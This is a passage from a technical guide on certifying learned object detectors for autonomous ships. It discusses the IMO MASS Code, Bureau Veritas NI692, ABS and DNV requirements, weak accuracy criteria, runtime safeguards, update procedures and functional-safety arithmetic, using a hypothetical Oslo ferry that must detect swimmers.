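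Some of the new encounters should go into the fixed set for the regression test and the rest into training. Hodge and colleagues add that new data can require retraining the monitor as well as the detector, and updating the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. A monitor that keeps its old reference data will go on flagging rafts that the detector has since learned to recognise. If the same bend in the channel triggers a fallback every evening, the builder may do better to exclude that bend from the ODD after sunset until the new version passes its tests there.

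## What classification societies require

Before the ship enters service, the builder must persuade two bodies that the detector, the monitor and the fallback are good enough. The flag administration, the authority of the country that registers the ship, applies international and national law. The classification society applies its own technical rules, and administrations often also authorise it to issue their certificates.

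### What each approval proves

According to the American Bureau of Shipping's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024), the society's "Requirements" are mandatory for class, whereas its "Guides" cover only optional notations, the short codes on a class certificate that mark special features. The society changed this document from a Guide to Requirements in July 2022, and any ship in its class with a permanently installed autonomous function now needs the notation AUTONOMOUS.

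Bureau Veritas's NI692 is a guidance note, which carries less weight than class rules, and it gives recommendations for assessing a machine learning system. DNV publishes the AROS class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, a class guideline (CG-0264), and recommended practices on machine learning (RP-0665) and AI-enabled systems (RP-0671).

The decisions that a society takes under such documents also prove different things.

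| Decision | What the society examines | What it proves about a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in principle | A concept, mostly on paper | The idea looks feasible, though the detector may not exist yet |
| Type approval | A product's design and tests of a specimen | This version passed the tests listed in the certificate |
| Class notation | The function as installed on one ship | This version, on this ship, met the agreed criteria within the stated limits |
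| Periodic survey | Condition, records and changes | The crew has maintained the system and reported its modifications |

The American Bureau of Shipping defines approval in principle as a statement that a novel design complies with the intent of its rules, subject to conditions for the final design. A company can therefore announce this approval before anyone has measured how often its system misses a swimmer. Type approval is stronger evidence, but a detector that passed with a camera 20 metres above the water may do worse with one at 3 metres. A buyer should ask which software version the society examined and which waters and encounters the examination covered.

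### The IMO code for autonomous ships

Classification societies work within a framework set by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. In May 2026, its safety committee adopted the non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which took effect on 1 July. The code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main safety convention, which chiefly means ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages. Neither of DNV's Oslofjord vessels falls under it, because the ferry carries passengers and the container ship never leaves Norway. The committee invited governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable, and the code's principles are useful for both Oslofjord vessels.

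Approval takes five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval, and operation. The system has to be as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be, and the applicant agrees on the criteria and the assessment plan with the flag administration. The code gives no figure for how often a conventional ship's lookout spots a swimmer. A builder who wants to compare the detector with a lookout could ask experienced officers to watch for the same test swimmers from the same position and in the same light.

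The code has no separate clause on lookout, but it requires compliance with the collision regulations, which contain the lookout rule. It also requires an autonomous navigation system to maintain "adequate situational awareness". The system must continuously monitor the information it needs, interpret the situation and predict how it will develop. The code allows remote operators to keep the watch from shore. It lists no objects and sets no detection distances, so the builder still has to cover swimmers, nets and tows in its own risk assessment.

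It is more specific about leaving the operational design domain (ODD). An autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is inside its ODD, and an alert should sound when a critical system exceeds its limits or is about to. As in NI692, the ship is then in no more than a degraded state as long as it stays inside its operational envelope.

When the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. The builder has to describe how the ship enters and recovers from that state, make the response testable, and show that it avoids harm to people and other ships. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. For example, a builder whose only fallback is to stop would have to justify stopping in a fairway with a cargo ship approaching. If the ship cannot maintain the fallback state, contingency plans apply.

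Bureau Veritas uses much the same terms, but its example of a fallback in NI692 is a switch to manual control. On an uncrewed ship, this requires a working connection to shore. The IMO code calls for measures against a lost or degraded connection, including a fallback state when necessary.

The grey raft that the camera mistook for waves would not necessarily trigger any of these provisions, because the ferry is inside its ODD and every component works as designed. The closest match is the code's definition of a systemic failure, which includes failures caused by flaws or oversights in a system's structure. IMO asks for risk assessments that cover such hazards and for redundant subsystems that keep the ship working through them. A second copy of the same detector would add little redundancy, since it would probably miss the same raft.

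The code also allows provisional certificates, which let a ship operate in a set area for a set period during testing. Its individual systems must first have passed their own tests, and the trials need extra safeguards, such as a different mode of operation. Simulation may support full-scale testing but should not replace it.

A provisional period may not produce enough rare encounters. If the Oslo ferry met a swimmer in its path once every 100 hours, the 59 encounters needed to rule out a 5% miss rate would take 5,900 hours, or about 16 months at twelve hours a day. The builder would have to stage most of them.

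### The file that NI692 asks for

NI692 is the most complete public guide to what a classification society might want to see from the builder of a learned detector. It lists 18 documents in six groups. The last column of the table below applies them to the Oslo ferry.

| Group | Documents | What the ferry's file could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Operational description | Operational context, functional analysis, human oversight, roles | Route, speed limits, objects to find, who responds to an alarm |
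| Risk management | Risk assessment, mitigation layers, bias assessment, impact assessment, reassessment | Missed swimmers and rafts, second sensor, conditions with few recordings |
| Data | Collection, preprocessing | Date, place and camera of each recording, and how the frames were split |
| Model development | Design, evaluation | Network, known weaknesses, scores by object and condition |
| System development | Validation, technical environment, implementation | Trials on the water, hardware and software versions, safeguards |
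| Operation | Monitoring, maintenance | Logs, drift checks, update procedure |

Bureau Veritas divides the work between a provider, who develops the system, and a deployer, who adapts, operates and supervises it. One company can be both. The provider evaluates the model, and the deployer then validates the complete system on data from real operation. This would give the ferry's operator a reason to run its own encounters off Hovedøya instead of relying on the developer's test set. In NI692, Bureau Veritas also asks for a record of conflicts of interest. For example, if a data supplier also helps to evaluate the model, an independent team should review the data's quality.

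The functional analysis breaks a task into steps and marks those that rely on machine learning. In the sample, warning of a possible collision depends on detecting a target, which involves a camera that records the image, a processor that prepares it and a learned model that finds the target. A builder could use the breakdown to show at which steps the system could miss the kayak and which other component would detect it.

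The file also has to state how much a person supervises the system. Under NI692's four degrees of oversight, a supervisor ashore who steps in only after an alarm is "out of the loop" because they can intervene in real time but don't monitor the system continuously. The risk assessment must then address the case where the detector misses a swimmer and no alarm sounds.

The data documents can help an assessor find distribution shift. They should record each dataset's origin, date, size, processing and likely biases, and the training data should represent real operating conditions as far as possible. In the sample, developers trained a detector on 50,000 images of vessels and obstacles, mostly taken in daylight, so the sample model sheet lists reduced accuracy in low light. But the sample operating context, which seems to describe the same ship, allows it to sail at night. An assessor should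 compare the two documents and ask for night tests or a daylight limit.

NI692 warns against data leakage and advises that the training set should not share "instances" with the other sets. Read literally, this would allow successive frames of one video to be split between sets, so the file should state that each voyage belongs to only one set.

### Why 0.80 is a weak criterion

The evaluation report covers eight qualities: performance, robustness, reproducibility, confidence, security, complexity, explainability and interpretability. For each one, the builder chooses at least one metric, justifies it, sets an acceptable score and reports the result. Confidence includes uncertainty estimation, so calibration and conformal intervals would fit there, but the sample report has no row for confidence. The sample report's rows for performance and robustness are as follows.

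| Metric | Acceptable score | Sample result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 0.90 | 0.905 on the test data |
| Intersection over union | Mean of at least 0.75 | Mean 0.77, lowest 0.69 |
| Accuracy under adversarial changes | At least 0.85 | Mean 0.88, lowest 0.83 |
| Accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs | At least 0.80 | Mean 0.82, lowest 0.76 |

The adversarial test uses the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. It measures resistance to manipulation more than to fog or a dirty lens.

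In a sample report in its guidance note, Bureau Veritas rates a mean of 0.82 on out-of-distribution inputs as "acceptable", although the lowest result was below the criterion. It doesn't explain whether the results range over places, conditions or repeated runs. If each came from a different harbour, the mean would hide a harbour where the detector failed. The numbers are illustrative, not limits that every ship has to meet, but builders may well copy them.

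A larger problem is what accuracy counts. Suppose the ferry's detector meets 1,000 objects in a harbour it has never seen.

| Object | Number | Detected and named correctly | No box at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships and buoys | 940 | 800 | 0 |
| Kayaks | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Swimmers | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 40 |

The accuracy is 820 / 1,000 = 0.82, exactly the sample's passing score, even though the detector missed every swimmer. NI692 defines accuracy as correct predictions divided by all predictions. That definition excludes the 40 objects without a predicted box, which raises the score to 820 / 960 = 0.85.

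When there are false alarms, the wrong change to a detector can raise its accuracy. If the detector also marks 100 wave crests as objects, the accuracy is 820 / 1,060 = 0.77 and the system fails. The builder could then raise the score threshold until the detector no longer marks the wave crests. If it also stops detecting the last 20 kayaks, the accuracy becomes 800 / 940 = 0.85 and the system passes, although it no longer finds any kayaks or swimmers.

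The result also depends on which out-of-distribution inputs the builder chooses. Familiar ships in unfamiliar light test how the detector handles distribution shift, while rafts test how it handles unknown objects, which a closed-set detector can never classify correctly. The results for these two kinds of input should be reported in separate rows.

NI692 leaves the choice of metrics open, so the builder can propose better ones in the same format. For the Oslo ferry, the builder might propose the following metrics, with criteria that are only starting points for discussion with the society.

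| Quality | Metric | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Swimmers reported before the ferry is 30 metres away, counted by encounter | None missed in 59, in each kind of light |
| Robustness to new waters | The same count in a harbour kept out of training | At most one missed in 93 |
| Robustness to unknown objects | Rafts, logs and nets that the system treats as obstacles, whatever their name | At most two missed in 61 |
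| Confidence | Calibration error in each permitted port, by score group | No group more than 0.05 off |
| Confidence | Share of true ranges inside the 90% interval | At least 85% in each port |
| False alarms | Unnecessary stops per crossing | Fewer than one in 50 |

The third row allows a 10% miss rate, while the first two allow 5%. The file needs to give a reason for the difference, for instance that the ferry can survive hitting a log. A raft with somebody on it belongs in the 5% group.

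### Safeguards and trials

In NI692, Bureau Veritas asks the deployer to install automatic safeguards that respond when performance scores fall outside their limits, when input data are poor or missing, when the ship operates outside its intended domain, or when the system behaves abnormally. For each trigger, the file should state how the system detects it, what the system does and whom it notifies. The limits should be as strict as possible, and Bureau Veritas may reject them. For example, it might consider a maximum error rate of 0.3 insufficient.

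The sample log, recorded in heavy rain, shows three limits: a delay of at most 1.5 seconds, an error rate of at most 0.08 and a confidence of at least 80%. The system can measure the delay directly, but at sea it could estimate the error rate only from charted buoys and ships with AIS.

The confidence limit can trigger the safeguard in the wrong cases. The raft that the detector called a boat with a score of 0.97 would pass, while the correctly located kayak at 0.64 would trigger the safeguard. If the detector misses a swimmer, there is no box or confidence score, so the safeguard is not triggered. NI692 calls this a silent failure, and evidence about such failures has to come from trials.

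NI692 also lets the deployer specify circumstances, such as heavily blurred images, that justify exceeding a limit. Each exception needs a matching operational response, so if the deployer accepts a poor score in glare, the ferry should slow down in glare.

The validation trials cover the operator's controls, real conditions, the four states of the operational envelope, and both expected and unexpected conditions. In the sample, the system responds to an override in 0.78 seconds on average and 0.95 seconds at most. The limit is one second, in which the ferry moves about 2.6 metres at 5 knots. These times don't include the supervisor's response. A person may need more than 20 seconds to understand the situation, so the trial should also start with a supervisor who is busy with another ferry.

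The IMO code doesn't specify a time either. It calls for operators to have "ample time" and enough information to gain situational awareness, and to be able and prepared to take over at all times. One of its examples is relevant to the supervisor with ten ferries. If an administration has approved a control centre for one ship, adding a second may require a review of the approval.

NI692 doesn't cover language models, so a vision-language model that chooses the fallback manoeuvre, as in the trials by Christensen and colleagues, would need a separate assessment. It also excludes the integration of a learned system into a larger one, although the validation trials do include compatibility with the broader system. The ferry's detector feeds a tracker and a planner, and whether the ferry avoids the swimmer depends on all three, so the builder should count encounters for the three together.

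### How the American requirements differ

The American Bureau of Shipping gives each autonomous function a category and a supervision level. For example, AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2) means navigation under periodic supervision by operators on board and ashore. The Oslo supervisor, who acts only after a notification, would correspond to RO3. The requirements do not cover uncrewed operation as such. The society considers fully autonomous and uncrewed vessels case by case, so the ferry could not rely on these requirements alone.

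The society rates each function's risk as low, medium or high, depending on how closely people supervise it and how serious a failure would be. It accepts either simulation or physical tests for low-risk functions and asks for both at the other levels. For machine learning, the applicant must submit the data sources, the training method, the evaluation criteria and results, the version record, a monitoring plan, a risk assessment and the model's operating limits.

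One data rule could prevent tests in new waters. It requires training and test sets to be independent and "have similar statistical properties". The similarity requirement makes sense for an ordinary test, because a test set of very different images would not show whether the training had worked. But if a builder applied it to every test, it would exclude a harbour kept out of training, because that harbour is different. The solution is to run two tests, one on unseen voyages in familiar waters and one in the new harbour, and to label which is which.

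The test plan also has to identify all operational situations the function may encounter, including degraded sensors. Since nobody can list every unknown object, a builder can instead list the traits that make objects hard to detect, such as sitting low in the water, matching the colour of the waves, being thin or partly hidden, or moving oddly, and test several objects with each trait.

| Question | IMO code | Bureau Veritas, NI692 | American Bureau of Shipping |
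|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Not mandatory | Guidance | Mandatory in its class for permanently installed autonomous functions |
| Who sets the passing score | Applicant, in agreement with the administration | Provider and deployer; the society may reject runtime limits | Applicant submits criteria for review |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Verification plan considers unexpected inputs | Robustness scores, including out-of-distribution accuracy | Test plan covers all operational situations |
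| Simulation | Should not replace full-scale tests | One of several methods, beside real-world trials | Enough alone only for low-risk functions |
| Loss of normal operation | Predefined, tested fallback states | Automatic safeguards and fallback plans | Operator can retake control at all times |

### No agreed detection score

None of the three texts sets a minimum detection score for all detectors. Germany's maritime agency, BSH, surveyed the market for electro-optical sensors and AI assistance for crews and found 26 systems, 15 with AI-based object detection. It also compared such a system with ships' installed night-vision equipment in the German Bight in autumn 2023 and spring 2024. Its *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance* left the acceptable thresholds for mAP and IoU to later discussion at IMO.

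The code that IMO has since adopted is goal-based and technology-neutral, and it leaves the criteria to each applicant and administration. Two ships with the same detector could therefore face different limits under different flags.

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the organisation planned to re-establish its working group in December 2026 to prepare a phase in which governments gather experience with the code. It expects to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. A builder applying before then will probably have to negotiate the detection criteria case by case.

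A common mAP threshold would be easy to check but could mislead, because mAP leaves out objects outside the class list and gives little indication of how early the detector finds them. A common test would be more useful. It could specify an object, a distance, the sea and light conditions, and the number of encounters. IMO already has performance standards for night-vision equipment on high-speed craft, and BSH lists them among its references. A similar standard for learned detectors would also need objects that developers had not seen before the test, since any fixed list would soon enter the training data.

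### Updates after approval

Approval covers a particular version of the system in a particular operational context. Under NI692, every update has to go through each stage of the life cycle, with new evaluation and validation reports. A change that affects the operational context requires a new approval. Some changes to the ferry are hard to classify in this way.

| Change | Effect on the operational context | Likely consequence under NI692 |
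|---|---|---|
| Retraining to find small boats better at night, when night sailing is already allowed | None | New reports |
| Adding a port | New waters | New approval |
| Raising the speed limit | New operating limit | New approval |
| Adding a kayak class | Probably none | New reports |
| Moving the camera 2 metres higher | Unclear | Agree with the society beforehand |

The first row resembles the sample in NI692, in which the deployer updates a detector after feedback from operators and tells them a week in advance. Such an update could make the detector worse in an old port, as in the earlier regression test, even though it looks harmless. The rule on new approval would not apply because the operating context would not have changed. The society would notice the problem only if the evaluation report gave results for each port, which is a good reason to make the fixed set of encounters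 part of the approved maintenance procedure.

The American Bureau of Shipping goes further and wants to review modifications to approved systems whatever their effect on the operating context, so the retrained detector would go back to the society. The IMO code provides for an additional survey after major modifications, including software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. If a change alters the concept of operations, the owner also has to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

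### Systems that learn in service

All these procedures are hard to apply to a network that updates itself at sea. If the network changed once an hour, a year of continuous sailing would produce 8,760 versions, each with its own possible regressions. The case that such systems cannot yet be certified is strong, at least where the network's output controls the ship.

NI692 doesn't prohibit learning in service, but Bureau Veritas asks for a qualified expert to supervise and document it continuously, and for a qualified operator to monitor live updates. This supervision could catch a sudden collapse in the scores. It would be unlikely to catch a slow decline in swimmer detection, because an expert watching the system sees few swimmers in a week and gets no alarm for those the network misses.

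A builder can avoid the problem by letting a copy of the model learn while the approved version steers. The copy processes the same images but has no influence on the ship. After a few months the builder freezes the copy, runs the regression test and submits it as an ordinary update. The ferry benefits from the learning later, but each version that steers it has passed the same tests.

Another possibility is to let the system change only a few numbers, within limits that the society has approved. One such number could be the temperature T from the calibration step, which divides every raw score. If the system may adjust T between 1 and 3 as conditions change, an object's score at any T in that range lies between its scores at 1 and 3, because the score moves in only one direction as T rises. A kayak that scores 0.24 at T = 1 scores about 0.41 at T = 3. A detection that is above the threshold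 at both ends is therefore above it throughout, so testing the two ends is enough. Testing the ends would not be enough for the network's millions of weights, because there is no simple relation between a weight and the detection of a swimmer.

Researchers are also studying how to write the certification requirement itself. In *VerifAI*, Koch, Stach and colleagues (2024) worked with BSH on objective-based standards for certifying decision-making devices on semi-autonomous vessels. These standards specify what a device has to achieve and leave the design open, which suits learned detectors because an assessor can't read their weights like ordinary program code. The objective still has to be measurable, and for swimmers that means specifying encounters, distances and an agreed miss rate.

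### What functional safety adds

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that sets limits on how often a protective function may fail. Its main standard is IEC 61508, which IMO refers to for risk assessment and software. The lowest of the standard's safety integrity levels, SIL 1, requires a function in frequent use to have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

Suppose again that a swimmer is in the ferry's path once every 100 hours, and that the detector misses 1% of swimmers. That gives one dangerous miss per 10,000 hours, which is ten times the limit. Meeting the limit with the detector alone would require a miss rate below 0.1%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 2,995 encounters without a miss, more than most builders could stage.

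| Arrangement | Swimmers in the path | Missed | Dangerous misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera alone | 1 in 100 hours | 1% | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| With a thermal camera that catches 90% of the rest | 1 in 100 hours | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Colour camera alone, route kept away from the beach | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1% | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Thermal camera and changed route | 1 in 1,000 hours | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |

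The two middle arrangements only just reach the limit, and the last has some margin. If the two cameras' misses were independent, the builder could test them separately, with 299 encounters for the colour camera and 29 for the thermal one. But a swimmer with a wet cap in choppy water may be hard for both to detect. The builder should therefore test both cameras on the same encounters and include many that are difficult for the colour camera, since those are the ones where the thermal camera is needed.

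The calculation also shows why an assessor may care as much about the route as about the network. In this example, keeping away from the beach reduces the number of encounters tenfold, and the builder can check that by counting swimmers over a summer. A tenfold improvement in the network would be much harder to prove. The changed route has to go into the ODD as a firm limit, with an alert if the ferry strays from it. The count needs repeating when a new bathing place opens.
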